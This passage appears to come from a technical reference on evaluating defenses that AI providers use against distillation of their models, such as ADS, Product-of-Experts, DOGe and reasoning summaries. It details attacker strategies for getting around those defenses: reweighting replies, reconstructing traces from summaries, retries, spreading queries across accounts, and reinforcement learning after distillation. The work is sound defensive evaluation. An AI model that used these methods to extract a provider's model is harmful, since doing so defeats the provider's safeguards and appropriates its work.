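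Reweighting also works only if some of the replies are useful. Allouah and colleagues examined the public GSM8K data released with Ma and colleagues' trace-rewriting defense, in which the student's accuracy fell from 57.7% to 8.6%. The rewriting had cut the median reasoning trace from 240 words to two. No choice of weights would let an attacker recover the reasoning from such replies, but the defense also withholds it from customers who want to see it.

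### Product-of-Experts and its cost

To avoid the extra computation that ADS needs, Allouah and colleagues tried a cheaper estimate of value, the gap between the teacher's log-probability for a reply and the proxy's. A large gap suggests that the teacher has an ability the student lacks. Using this estimate in the provider's simple rule gives Product-of-Experts (PoE), which draws each token from

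$$\tilde p(x)\;\propto\;\exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\Big[(1-\gamma)\log p_T(x)+\gamma\log p_P(x)\Big]\right)$$

where $p_T$ and $p_P$ are the teacher's and the proxy's probabilities for the token, and $\gamma$ sets how much the proxy counts. Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.1, while the proxy gives them 0.1 and 0.6. With $\gamma = 0.65$ and a temperature of 1, the combined scores are 0.21 and 0.32, so the proxy's favorite becomes the likelier choice even though the teacher strongly preferred the other token.

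PoE needs only one pass through the proxy for each token. It added 64% to generation time on GSM8K, about a third of what ADS added. Its reasoning traces are also easier to follow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated how well a reader could check each step and gave PoE more high scores than ADS. It was not shown which defense had produced each trace. Its ratings agreed fairly well with a human's on 30 traces.

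Against a passive student, ADS appears to be the stronger defense on GSM8K, where the student scores 34% under ADS and 39% under PoE. Against the reweighting student, PoE leads by 2 points, but that is only about one standard error, so the two are effectively tied. PoE is then the better choice because it is faster and more readable. It still isn't cheap for a large provider, and it protects little, since the reweighting student loses only about 7 points.

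A bigger concern is that customers may get worse answers. At the GSM8K setting, the proxy counts almost twice as much as the teacher in choosing each token. The teacher's accuracy held up well on these tests, but a 3-billion-parameter proxy can handle much of school mathematics. On a task that only the teacher can do, the proxy could reduce accuracy much more. A provider should test PoE on the abilities it most wants to protect, where the gap between the models is largest.

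### A lower bound, with conditions

Allouah and colleagues call the leakage they measured a lower bound. Their attacker asks each question once and only reweights the answers it collects. An attacker that can also retry, clean up the text or choose better prompts could still use this method, so the best such attacker should do at least as well. A student score of 51.5% on GSM8K therefore means that ADS leaks at least that much, apart from random error.

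The lower bound of 51.5% holds only for attackers that, like this one, have this kind of student and 2,246 held-out problems with reference solutions. An attacker with no reference data could do worse.

An attacker with over 2,000 good worked solutions in its held-out set could also train on them directly. The undefended result suggests that the held-out set does little by itself when used only for weighting, but it doesn't show what training on it would do. The experiment doesn't include a student trained on the held-out examples plus all the defended replies, equally weighted, so an evaluator should add one as a control. If that student performs as well as the reweighting student, much of the apparent leakage is information that the attacker already had.

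### Tasks without an answer key

An attacker that wants legal memos or research plans usually has neither an answer key nor reference solutions, so a test on GSM8K may overstate what such an attacker can do with the replies it collects.

A fixed set of examples is easier to get than an answer key for every prompt. A company could pay experts for 200 good memos and use them to weight thousands of the teacher's replies. At $50 each, the memos would cost $10,000. Nobody has published how small the set can be before the weights stop helping. An evaluator can measure this on GSM8K by repeating the test with, say, 2,246, 200 and 20 held-out problems.

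The attacker can also judge replies by how well they suit its student, which requires no reference data. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) describes a common version, which keeps the candidate that the student finds most predictable but also requires a correct answer. This could backfire on defended replies, because loops are very predictable and ADS produces many of them. Predictability wasn't a reliable guide on clean data either. When Yang and colleagues chose the most predictable of 33 solutions to each problem, four of their five students scored within 1.5 points of students trained on random choices.

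They propose the Rank-Surprisal Ratio instead:

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\sum_t\min(\text{rank}_t,\,100)}{\sum_t-\ln p_S(t)}$$

The rank of a token is its place in the student's list of likely next tokens, with 1 at the top. The denominator adds up how surprising the tokens are. A low ratio means that the reply contains tokens to which the student assigns low probability but which it still ranks near the top of its list. Compared with random choice, choosing the solution with the lowest ratio raised students' scores by 6 to 8 points, and choosing the one that a language model judged best raised them by 3 to 6.

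The ratio might also catch damage from ADS. Suppose a clean reply of 300 tokens has an average surprisal of 0.65 and a ratio of 2.9, which is typical of good training data in the study. If 300 tokens of repetition follow, each repeated token adds 1 to the numerator and almost nothing to the denominator, so the ratio rises to about 4.4. The attacker would prefer a cleaner reply if it had one. TARS may be harder to catch because it leaves no repetitive tail. These are predictions from the formula, since Yang and colleagues tested only undefended replies, mainly in mathematics.

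The gains also depended on variety among the candidates. The 33 came from eleven teachers, and the selected data beat the best single teacher's data by at most slightly more than a point. An attacker that collects from several providers could benefit more from this method than one with four similar replies from a single teacher.

Computing power matters less here than reference data. *LARK* (2026) uses an ordinary forward pass to estimate how much a student can learn from a reply, so it doesn't need a separate gradient for each one. A well-funded attacker could compute the gradients anyway. For open-ended tasks, the evaluator should therefore test at least one attacker with a small set of expert examples and one with only its student and a general language model to act as judge. People should grade the final students without knowing which data each one trained on.

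## Choosing the attacker's model and its training after distillation

The same replies, collected and cleaned by an attacker, can improve one student model a lot and another hardly at all, so the evaluator has to choose which models to train. The evaluator also has to decide when to measure them, since an attacker who wants the best mathematics or coding model would probably keep training after distillation.

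### One defense, different students

Li and colleagues tested DOGe, a defense that retrains the teacher's last layer, by training two small students on replies from the same teacher. On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B lost 12.9 points and Gemma-3-1b-it lost 22.7. On the common-sense test, Llama lost 9 points and Gemma lost 39, so an evaluator who used only Gemma would have reported more than four times as much protection as one who used only Llama.

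Gemma started with a higher score, so it could drop further. It ended at about a fifth of that score, which implies a drop from roughly 49% to 10%. Guessing among the five options would earn 20%, so a score of 10% suggests that the student often failed to give a usable answer. A little more training might fix that.

An undefended teacher can harm a student too. In one experiment in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 70.0% on three mathematics tests before distillation. Training on replies from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model raised its score to 80.1%, but training on replies from Qwen3-14B lowered it to 54.4%. The tests cut off answers at 2,048 tokens, so the score may have dropped because the student learned to write longer answers. A student that scores below its undistilled baseline therefore doesn't prove that a defense worked.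 The evaluator needs to compare it with a second student of the same kind, trained on undefended replies from the same teacher.

### How much the student resembles the proxy

ADS and DOGe choose changes based on how they affect a proxy student, so they protect the teacher only if those changes affect the attacker's student similarly. Savani and colleagues conclude that ADS can generalize across architectures, but their evidence is a single pair of 3-billion-parameter models, a Qwen proxy and a Llama student. Allouah and colleagues used the same pair in their main experiments, so their results add little evidence about other pairs of models.

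The proxy will often resemble the teacher more than it resembles the attacker's student. These defenses compare or combine the two models' probabilities token by token, which is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens. For this reason, Li and colleagues chose proxies that share the teacher's vocabulary. An attacker who trains on text can use any student, including one with a different vocabulary.

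Li and colleagues also added a second proxy, which changed the student's losses by less than 1%. But both proxies were Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, and the test used only one student. Proxies from different model families might help more.

The proxy's size also matters. Allouah and colleagues replaced their 3-billion-parameter proxy with a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family and kept the same teacher and student. With ADS at its original strength, the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82% to 21%. Halving the strength restored it to 82%. At that setting, the passive student scored 40%, compared with 34% under the larger proxy, while the student that reweights its data scored about 52% with either proxy. Under Product-of-Experts, the smaller proxy lowered the teacher's accuracy by almost 4 points and raised the student's score with or without reweighting.

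*Hiding in Plain Sight* argues that a good defense shouldn't depend on knowing the student. Its method, TARS, uses no proxy, and the researchers tested it on four students from three families. They also compared how a teacher and a student rank the sentences of a trace by importance. Before distillation, Llama-3.2-3B's ranking on MATH traces had a correlation of 0.70 with the DeepSeek teacher's, and distillation raised it to 0.78. The high initial correlation is encouraging for the defense because it suggests that unrelated models already treat similar sentences as important. However, the result comes from one teacher-student pair and doesn't show that deleting those sentences harms every student equally.

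An evaluator can use a control from Savani and colleagues to test whether the proxy contributes anything. They randomly shuffled the ADS scores among the tokens and flipped some of their signs, which kept the changes just as large but removed their information about the proxy. If shuffled scores hurt a student from another family as much as real ones do, the damage comes from noise.

### Picking a set

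A reasonable minimum is four students, with a smaller and a larger one from each of two families, the proxy's and one other. Testing only students from the proxy's family would make the defense look stronger than it is. If all the students came from the other family, a failure could mean either that the method doesn't work or that it doesn't transfer.

Each student should also meet three conditions:

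- It gains clearly from undefended replies, by several times the variation between repeated runs.
- The developers of the defense didn't use it for tuning.
- It is a plausible starting point for the attacker in question. Many of the published tests use models of 1 to 3 billion parameters from 2024. These may suit a start-up with one graphics card, but the large companies accused of distillation have much stronger models of their own.

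The last condition is the hardest to meet, because training large students is expensive. An evaluator who can't afford it should at least check whether the defense protects less against the larger student than against the smaller one. In Ngo and Chattopadhyay's tests of stylistic corruption, the strongest of four students lost the least.

### What reinforcement learning can repair

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems favors the student's successful attempts, so if every attempt at a problem fails, the student learns nothing from it.

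For this reason, a student's accuracy right after distillation can be misleading. A better guide to what the student could still learn is pass@k, the probability of solving a problem at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose distillation raises $p$, the student's chance of solving a hard problem in one attempt, from 0 to 0.05. The student will still fail a single-attempt test 95% of the time, but it has a 34% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, and reinforcement learning can build on that success.

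*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* reports that distillation did more than reinforcement learning to raise pass@k at high $k$, while reinforcement learning did more for accuracy on a single attempt. The researchers' explanation is that distillation heavily penalizes a student for assigning low probability to any of the teacher's replies, so the student spreads its probability over many approaches, including some it can't yet carry out. Reinforcement learning concentrates the probability on approaches that already work. They call the pass@k part of this explanation speculative.

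A defense could therefore lower a student's accuracy while still letting the attacker get most of what they wanted. Tests that can't include reinforcement learning could measure pass@k, which only takes more sampling. However, nobody has shown how well pass@k predicts the outcome of reinforcement learning when the student was trained on defended replies.

### Distillation, reinforcement learning, or both

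The study first compared distillation with reinforcement learning to see whether a capable attacker would have reason to use the latter. Each student was trained on the same questions with each method separately, and the smaller students were also trained with distillation followed by reinforcement learning. The teachers were Qwen2.5 models that had gone through reinforcement learning, with 1.5 billion parameters for the smallest student and 14 billion for the others. The scores are average accuracy in percent on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva Math, another test drawn from the MATH problems.

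| Student | Before training | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |

Combining distillation with reinforcement learning beat either method alone for all five students, so an attacker with the computing power and the answer keys would do both. AI companies already combine them in ordinary training. For instance, DeepSeek's published account of R1 describes three rounds of distillation followed by reinforcement learning. Yet an evaluation that Anthropic published in August 2026 stops after distillation.

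The last two columns also show how much distillation adds to reinforcement learning, which is the gain a defense tries to prevent. The Llama and Gemma students gained 6 to 7 points from it, while the Qwen students gained about 1 point or less. Qwen2.5 models are a known problem in this kind of research, because reinforcement learning can improve them even when the rewards are spurious.

For students with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the study compared reinforcement learning with distillation but lacked the resources to test the two combined. Reinforcement learning worked better for two of the three students. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which tended to write Python code and make up the output. Reinforcement learning strengthened this tendency because the made-up outputs were often right, while distillation removed it.

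### ADS after reinforcement learning

The study then tested ADS with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the student and the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. The three strengths of ADS reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. An appendix repeats the test at the two milder strengths with Llama-3.2-3B as the student, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher and harder questions. The table gives average accuracy on the same three tests, before and after reinforcement learning (RL).

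| Training data | Qwen, before RL | Qwen, after RL | Llama, before RL | Llama, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Undefended replies | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| ADS, teacher loses 10% | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| ADS, teacher loses 30% | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| ADS, teacher loses 86% | 13.1 | 34.3 | – | – |

For the Qwen student, the two milder settings looked effective at first, with deficits of 3 and 7 points, but both deficits vanished after reinforcement learning. At the strongest setting, reinforcement learning reduced the deficit from 25 points to 6. The researchers attribute the remaining deficit to the teacher, which had become too bad for any provider to sell.

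This is weaker evidence against ADS than the paper's title suggests. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on undefended replies scored only 0.3 points higher than the one that had never seen a teacher, so reinforcement learning may close the gap only because distillation had stopped mattering. The best counterexample is Minerva Math, where undefended distillation left the student 2.5 points ahead of reinforcement learning alone, and the students from the two milder ADS settings kept almost all of that lead.

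With Llama, by contrast, the deficits grew after reinforcement learning, from 1.4 to 5.6 points at the first setting and from 4.5 to 6.5 at the second. Both students ended up scoring lower than the one that had skipped distillation. The researchers suggest that these students may simply have had a worse teacher, but accept that ADS can work in some cases. An evaluator could distinguish between the two explanations by adding a student whose teacher is equally inaccurate for another reason, such as a high temperature.

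The baseline trained with reinforcement learning alone may not be properly matched. Llama's scores in that condition are identical on all three tests to its scores in the study's main comparison, where it trained on easier questions, so both sets of scores may come from the same model. A mismatch wouldn't affect the comparison between defended and undefended replies.

For a provider, the more damaging result may be that at two weaker ADS settings, the Llama student did as well right after distillation, without any reinforcement learning, as it did when trained on undefended replies. The defense had a noticeable effect only once the teacher had lost at least 10% of its accuracy, which the researchers think is already too much for a commercial product.

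### Learning from summaries

Several providers return a summary of the reasoning instead of the full trace. The same study tested this defense, first with open models so that the full traces were available for comparison. The teacher was the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. One copy of the student model, Llama-3.2-3B, trained on the full traces, and another trained on approximate traces that a small model had written from the summaries.

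| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full traces, before RL | 33.4 | 13.7 | 12.4 |
| Approximate traces, before RL | 24.0 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| RL only | 40.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 |
| Full traces, after RL | 48.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 |
| Approximate traces, after RL | 36.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 |

Right after distillation, the summaries seemed to have protected the teacher on every test. After reinforcement learning, the two students scored almost the same on Minerva Math and MATH500, and both were well ahead of the student with no teacher. The study focuses on these two tests because attackers mostly want help with hard problems. That is reasonable, but on GSM8K the student with approximate traces was still 12 points behind the other and did worse than the student with no teacher.

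After a second round of distillation and reinforcement learning, on harder questions, the GSM8K scores were level at 48–49%, but a gap of about 2 to 3 points had opened on the harder tests, in favor of the full traces. Training on summaries may therefore leave a persistent attacker with a slightly weaker model, even if the difference doesn't appear after one round.

Two controls help explain the gain. When the small model wrote solutions without seeing the summaries, its traces brought no benefit on the hard tests after reinforcement learning, so the useful information came from the teacher. When the student trained directly on the summaries, it improved at first but ended no better than with reinforcement learning alone. An evaluator who trained students only on raw summaries would have concluded that the defense works.

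The researchers repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, and disclosed their results to the three companies. They obtained full traces for comparison from Claude and GPT-5 mini, but not from Gemini. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the approximate traces again scored close to students trained on the full ones. Students trained on the full traces averaged 29.1% across all three tests for Claude and 28.8% for GPT-5 mini, compared with 24.3% for reinforcement learning alone.

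These averages are slightly lower than the 30.5% that the same student reached with traces from the open Qwen teacher, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a far more capable model. The student may be too small to benefit from better reasoning than the Qwen model already supplies. If so, testing it would also be a poor way to detect what a summary leaves out. The researchers checked for a ceiling and found that longer reasoning from Claude and a second round of training both raised the scores, so the student had some room to improve. But all the usable evidence comes from this one student. Qwen2.5 students ended at the same level with full traces, approximate traces or no distillation, and small Gemma and Falcon models were too weak for the test.

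Allouah and colleagues ran a simpler experiment without reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview return. The student's accuracy on GSM8K rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%, close to the 57% it reached with full traces from the undefended 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek teacher. Training on questions and final answers alone gave only 3%.

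Much of that jump may come from learning to work through a problem before answering, which almost any worked solutions could teach. Training students on the solutions that come with GSM8K would show how much the commercial models added. The advantage was smaller on MATH, where students scored 11% after training on final answers alone and 12% to 16% after training on the commercial models' reasoning.

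Both experiments suggest that summaries are not a strong defense for school mathematics. They provide less evidence about long programming tasks, where a summary may leave out hundreds of small decisions. The group that studied reinforcement learning expects coding agents to be vulnerable too, because they reveal many intermediate results, but it tested only mathematics.

### Did the defense make the attacker spend more?

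A defense can be useful even if the student eventually catches up, provided that catching up takes a lot of additional training. None of these experiments measured how much it takes. They compare final scores, and two students with the same score may have needed very different amounts of reinforcement learning to reach it.

The missing comparison has three students with the same starting model and the same problems. One trains on undefended replies and then with reinforcement learning, another trains on defended replies and then with reinforcement learning, and the third uses reinforcement learning alone. All three get the same total computation, including whatever the attacker spends on cleaning and distillation. The share of the benefit that the defense removes is then

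$$R=\frac{S_{\text{undefended}}-S_{\text{defended}}}{S_{\text{undefended}}-S_{\text{RL only}}}$$

where each $S$ is a student's score. At 0 the defense achieved nothing. At 1 the attacker would have done just as well without the teacher, and above 1 it would have done better. The Llama results for ADS would give about 1.6 and 1.8, if the baseline were matched and the computation equal. The Qwen results give no meaningful figure, because the denominator is only 0.3 points. An evaluator who sees a denominator that small should choose another student.

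A defense can slow a student's training without lowering its final score, so the evaluator should record each student's score throughout training. Suppose the student with undefended replies reaches a target score after 1,000 GPU-hours, the student with defended replies after 2,500 and the student without a teacher after 3,000. All three might end with the same score, but the defense would have cut the computation that distillation saves by three-quarters, from 2,000 GPU-hours to 500. The extra 1,500 hours might make a start-up give up but hardly affect a large company.

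The largest student trained with reinforcement learning in these experiments had 3 billion parameters, so nobody knows how the comparison would turn out for a student of the size a large company would train. If a company wants to copy legal writing and has no reliable way to grade it, the student's score right after distillation may still be close to its final score.

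## Reporting results for a range of assumed attackers

A student's score measures how a defense performs against one attacker. ADS can look strong or nearly useless depending on how many calls the attacker makes, how it cleans the replies and how it trains afterwards, so a single score leaves out most of what readers need to judge the defense. Libon and colleagues want every claim about a defense to state the query budget, data budget and interface it assumes. They also want anyone who proposes a defense to test it against several attackers, and they cite precedents from neighboring fields, including *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses Are Misleading* by Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) and *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* by Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025).

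They are partly concerned that readers outside the field, such as lawyers and policymakers, may treat a deployed defense as real protection for a company's work. Without a stated attacker, these readers can't know whether the defense would survive a better one.

### The baselines

The score of a student trained on defended replies means little by itself. An evaluator should publish five other scores with it.

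| Score | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Undistilled student | The starting model before any training, with the same prompts and the same way of extracting answers |
| Undefended student | The same model and the same attacker, with replies from the teacher without the defense |
| Teacher-free student | The same model, problems, reference solutions and computing power, but no replies from the teacher |
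| Undefended teacher | The score a customer gets without the defense |
| Defended teacher | The score a customer gets with it, through the interface that customers use |

The undefended student needs the same retries and clean-up as the defended one, so that the comparison separates the effect of the defense from the general benefit of cleaner data. The teacher-free student might use reinforcement learning alone, or train directly on the worked solutions that the attacker would otherwise use to weight the replies.

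For example, Jiang writes that removing the reasoning left the student well below its starting point in mathematics, but a reader can't tell how far below without the starting score.

The defended teacher's score also helps check whether the defense had any effect. When Jiang replaced 30% of the teacher's answers with deliberately wrong ones, the teacher lost 23.5% of its score on MATH-500, roughly as expected. On HumanEval+ it lost only 1.2%, because most of the "wrong" programs still passed the tests. The student therefore probably received very little wrong code, so the fact that its programming score didn't suffer is poor evidence that students can tolerate such code.

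### Recovery, and when it misleads

With these baselines, an evaluator can calculate how much of the benefit of distillation the attacker kept:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{S_{\text{defended}}-S_{\text{undistilled}}}{S_{\text{undefended}}-S_{\text{undistilled}}}$$

where each $S$ is a student's score. At 0 the attacker gained nothing from the teacher, and at 1 the defense made no difference. Unlike Jiang's distillation effectiveness, this ratio takes account of what the student could do beforehand. It can still mislead in several situations.

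If the student has little to learn, the denominator of the recovery ratio is small, so a little noise changes the ratio a lot. For example, if a student starts at 65% and reaches 67.8% with undefended replies, a random change of 2 points in the defended score moves recovery by 71 percentage points. In such a case the evaluator should report the scores and leave out the ratio.

A recovery of −50% protects the provider no better than a recovery of 0, unless the attacker uses the student without testing it. An attacker who tests it would notice that it is worse than the starting model and go back to that model.

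If the student was trained with reinforcement learning, the evaluator should measure recovery from the teacher-free student's score instead of the undistilled score, because the student would have improved without the teacher. Recovery then equals $1-R$, where $R$ is the share of the benefit that the defense removes.

Recovery also doesn't account for the attacker's goal. If distillation would raise a student from 20% to 80% and the defense limits it to 60%, recovery is 67%. The defense has succeeded if the attacker needs 70% for a product people would buy, but it has failed if 50% is enough.

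### Four attackers to test

The four attackers below were put together for this reference from the experiments and disclosures described above. No published evaluation has used this set, and the numbers are starting points that an evaluator should adjust to the product.

| | Passive copier | Local processor | Persistent customer | Well-funded competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Q$ | Equal to $D$ | Equal to $D$ | Matched-utility budget, or $2D$ if that is larger | $16D$ or more, spread over several accounts |
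| $D$ | About 5,000 public problems | Same | Same | 50,000 or more, including its own users' prompts |
| $P$ | Default settings of the main API | Same | Same | Every route on sale, with the most permissive real settings |
| Knowledge of the defense | None | Suspects one | Suspects one | Knows the method; full knowledge as a stress test |
| Reference material | None | Answer key and a few hundred worked solutions | Same | Same, plus other models as graders |
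| Student | Open model with 3 to 8 billion parameters | Same | Same | Largest the evaluator can train, from at least two families |
| Training | Supervised fine-tuning on every reply as received | Fine-tuning after the best clean-up, selection or reweighting | Same, with retries | Same, then reinforcement learning |

The first three attackers use the same interface, prompts and student. The gap between the first and second attackers measures the effect of what the attacker can do on its own machines, and the gap between the second and third measures the effect of retries. The persistent customer has a minimum budget of $2D$ to account for defenses that spoil the reasoning but leave the answers correct. Customers hardly need to retry under such a defense, so the matched-utility budget alone would make the second and third attackers almost identical.

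The competitor differs from the other attackers in nearly every row, so if a defense fails only against the competitor, the evaluator won't know which advantage was responsible. The evaluator can find out by giving the persistent customer one of those advantages at a time.

Each attacker may also use the methods of the weaker ones. For example, the local processor should also try training on the untouched replies, and keep whichever student scores best on validation problems. Scores with the same student model should then rise from left to right, apart from noise. If the persistent customer does clearly worse than the local processor, the evaluator has probably run the attack badly.

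If a defense alters replies only for accounts it suspects, the table needs another row showing the share of each attacker's replies that were altered. This share will usually be higher for a passive copier with one busy account than for a competitor that spreads its calls across many accounts.

### A worked report: ADS on GSM8K

Allouah and colleagues published half of the results such a report needs. At the setting they highlight, ADS lowered the teacher's accuracy from 87.2% to 82.1%. The undistilled student scored 0.8%.

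| Attacker | Student, undefended | Student, with ADS | Loss in points | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive copier | 57% | 34% | 23 | 59% |
| Local processor, reweighting only | 56.7% | 51.5% | 5 | 91% |
| Persistent customer | No test | No test | – | – |
| Well-funded competitor | No test | No test | – | – |

These results support the following sentences, and not much more:

- **Passive copier:** "A Llama-3.2-3B student whose owner asked 5,238 questions once each and trained on every reply scored 34% instead of 57%."
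- **Local processor:** "With the same replies, and 2,246 other solved problems to help weight them, the student scored 51.5% instead of 56.7%. Three training runs are too few to rule out that ADS made no difference."
- **The other two:** "We did not test these attackers at this setting."
- **Customers:** "The teacher gave 40% more wrong answers and took 2.9 times as long to generate its replies."

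A headline such as "ADS cuts student accuracy by 40%" would be arithmetically correct for the passive copier, since 23 is 40% of 57, but the cut is only 9% for the reweighting attacker.

The loss of 5.2 points has a standard error of about 1.5, estimated from only three runs per student. That estimate is so uncertain that a 95% interval has to extend about 4.2 standard errors on either side, rather than the roughly two that would be enough with many runs. The interval therefore runs from roughly −1 to 11 points. ADS probably did hurt the reweighting student, but a careful evaluator would do more runs before saying so.

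The recovery figures also depend on the undistilled student's strange score of 0.8%. If a better prompt had raised that score to 30%, recovery would be 15% for the passive copier and about 80% for the reweighting attacker. The passive copier's result would then look like a near success for the same defense instead of a partial failure. An evaluator who finds a starting score close to zero should first read some of the answers to see whether the model can't do the problems or only fails to present its answers in the expected form.

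Results from other studies, such as Libon and colleagues' tests of larger query budgets, belong in a note next to the table rather than in its empty rows, because the code, strengths and scoring method differ.

### Curves over strength and budget

Testing a defense at only one strength lets its developer choose the strength that looks best. It is better to test several strengths and plot the student's accuracy against the teacher's, with one line for each attacker. A provider can then decide how much accuracy its customers would accept losing and see how much protection that gives against each attacker. Allouah and colleagues plotted such curves for ADS and Product-of-Experts on GSM8K, using nine strengths of each. They fitted smooth lines, which can make noisy results look orderly, so it's important to also show the individual runs, as they did.

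The student's score should also be plotted against the query budget. If the score levels off at $2D$, a cap on calls would help only if it were very tight. If it's still rising at $4D$, the test stopped too early to find the attacker's best result.

Some points on a curve are less reliable than others. Libon and colleagues rightly stop their matched-utility line where the teacher can no longer solve 90% of the problems within 16 tries. Extending the line would have meant inventing data, because at $\lambda = 0.182$ the teacher solved only 67%, and even their underestimate of the budget was above $4D$, the largest they had tested.

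Measuring full curves for five defense strengths, four attackers, four student models and three seeds takes 240 training runs with the defense and 48 without it. Testing every strength on only one student model, and a single strength on the other three, reduces the total from 288 to 144. The evaluator should choose that single strength from the teacher's results before training any students. One option is the strongest setting that lowers the teacher's score for customers by no more than one point.

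### What repeated runs leave out

Repeating a run with new random seeds shows how much scores vary because of sampling and training, but not because of the choice of test problems. On a test with 1,319 problems, that choice alone gives a score near 50% a standard error of about 1.4 points, about the same as the reweighting student's variation between seeds. Since every student answers the same problems, the evaluator can reduce this error by comparing two students problem by problem.

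Other differences between experiments can be larger. In the main GSM8K results of Allouah and colleagues, the teacher scored 81.6% under Product-of-Experts with $\gamma = 0.65$. In a later experiment with newly generated replies and a stronger setting, $\gamma = 0.70$, it scored 83.5%. A stronger defense should lower accuracy, but here accuracy rose by about four times the combined standard error. With three seeds this could still be chance, and Allouah and colleagues warn against treating the second experiment as a repetition of the first. Still, the gap suggests that standard errors from a single experiment can make a result look more precise than it is.

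### The worst case and the average

An average over benchmarks can hide the customers who suffer most. These are the shares of its own score that the teacher lost in Jiang's tests:

| Defense | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | MT-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest paraphrase | 7.9% | 11.7% | 1.5% | 7.0% |
| 30% wrong answers | 23.5% | 1.2% | 4.6% | 9.8% |
| Reasoning removed | 83.9% | 7.4% | 2.1% | 31.1% |

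A programmer would suffer most from the paraphrasing, which sometimes broke working code, and would hardly notice the planted answers. The planted answers are much worse for someone doing mathematics. The mean loss doesn't show this difference between users, so the report should also give the largest loss.

The worst attack for the provider is the combination of attacker, student and task with the highest recovery. Reasoning removal protected mathematics but not programming, so its average across tasks overstates the protection against an attacker who wants a coding model.

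The highest of many noisy results is usually partly luck, so an evaluator who tries 48 combinations and reports the maximum will overstate the leak. The evaluator should rerun the highest-scoring combination with new seeds before publishing its result, and should also report how many combinations were tried.

### Quality and running cost for customers

The report also needs a measure of whether customers can follow the reasoning, such as the grades that Allouah and colleagues got from Claude Sonnet 4.6. They instructed the model to ignore length and style and to grade from 1 (a reader can't find any step to check) to 5 (every step is clear, relevant and checkable). Its grades differed from a human's by 0.4 points on average, which is accurate enough to compare defenses but not to detect a slight loss of quality.

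The judge model should be unrelated to the students. Jiang used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both as the student's starting model and as the judge of its conversation, and acknowledges that the judge may have favored models from its own family.

A report should give a defense's extra running time both per reply and per token. Product-of-Experts tended to write much shorter traces than the undefended teacher, so part of its speed advantage over ADS may come from writing less text. A customer who needs long replies might not see the same advantage.

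### Attacks that failed

The report should describe failed attacks along with the successful one, because a defense that survived twenty attacks has much stronger support than a defense that survived one. Libon and colleagues do this for ADS. Readers can see that they tried several ideas, and later evaluators can skip or improve the ones that failed, such as the perplexity filter.

An attack can also fail because of a bug. Before counting a failure in the defense's favor, the evaluator should try the same attack on a case where it ought to work, such as a reply with a known amount of artificial damage. The report should also say how much time and computing power went into each attempt, since "we tried reweighting and it didn't help" could describe an afternoon of work or a month.

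### How a developer reports its own defenses

Section 5.1.1 of the risk report Anthropic published in August 2026 covers its defenses against distillation. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blog post about the report, describes a definition of a successful attack. The attacker has to collect roughly 10,000 transcripts or more, and its student model has to improve on agentic tests in coding, hacking or biology.

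One of the defenses summarizes the model's reasoning. The other, connector text summarization, applies to what the model writes between tool calls. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrites passages of 50 to 500 tokens as shorter paraphrases. Anthropic tested the defenses by fine-tuning base models on transcripts from its production systems. Students improved clearly less in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic also disclosed a bug that had weakened the second defense on one product for a few days, and called the defenses "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them.

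Anthropic did better than most academic papers in some respects. It defined success, tested abilities that real attackers want, and admitted a mixed result. But the attacker seems close to the passive copier, and *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* points out that the evaluation stopped right after distillation. A defense could cause a clear drop for that attacker and still give almost no protection against the other three. Secrecy won't help much either, because Libon and colleagues report that leaked source code for Claude Code had already revealed a summarizer for text between tool calls.

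The threshold of 10,000 transcripts also looks too high. The *s1* and *SWE-smith* projects succeeded with 1,000 and about 5,000 examples, so neither would count as a successful attack under Anthropic's definition.

This defense may harm customers in a way that no accuracy test would detect. In *Fable 5 as an agent*, a forum post, a developer complains that text from the middle of a session arrived as a summary, with no way to opt out. The developer found the explanation in Amazon's user guide but not in Anthropic's documentation. One complaint is weak evidence of how many people are affected. Still, someone trying to find out why an agent deleted the wrong file needs the agent's exact words, so evaluations of this defense should include such tasks.

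### If strong attackers always win

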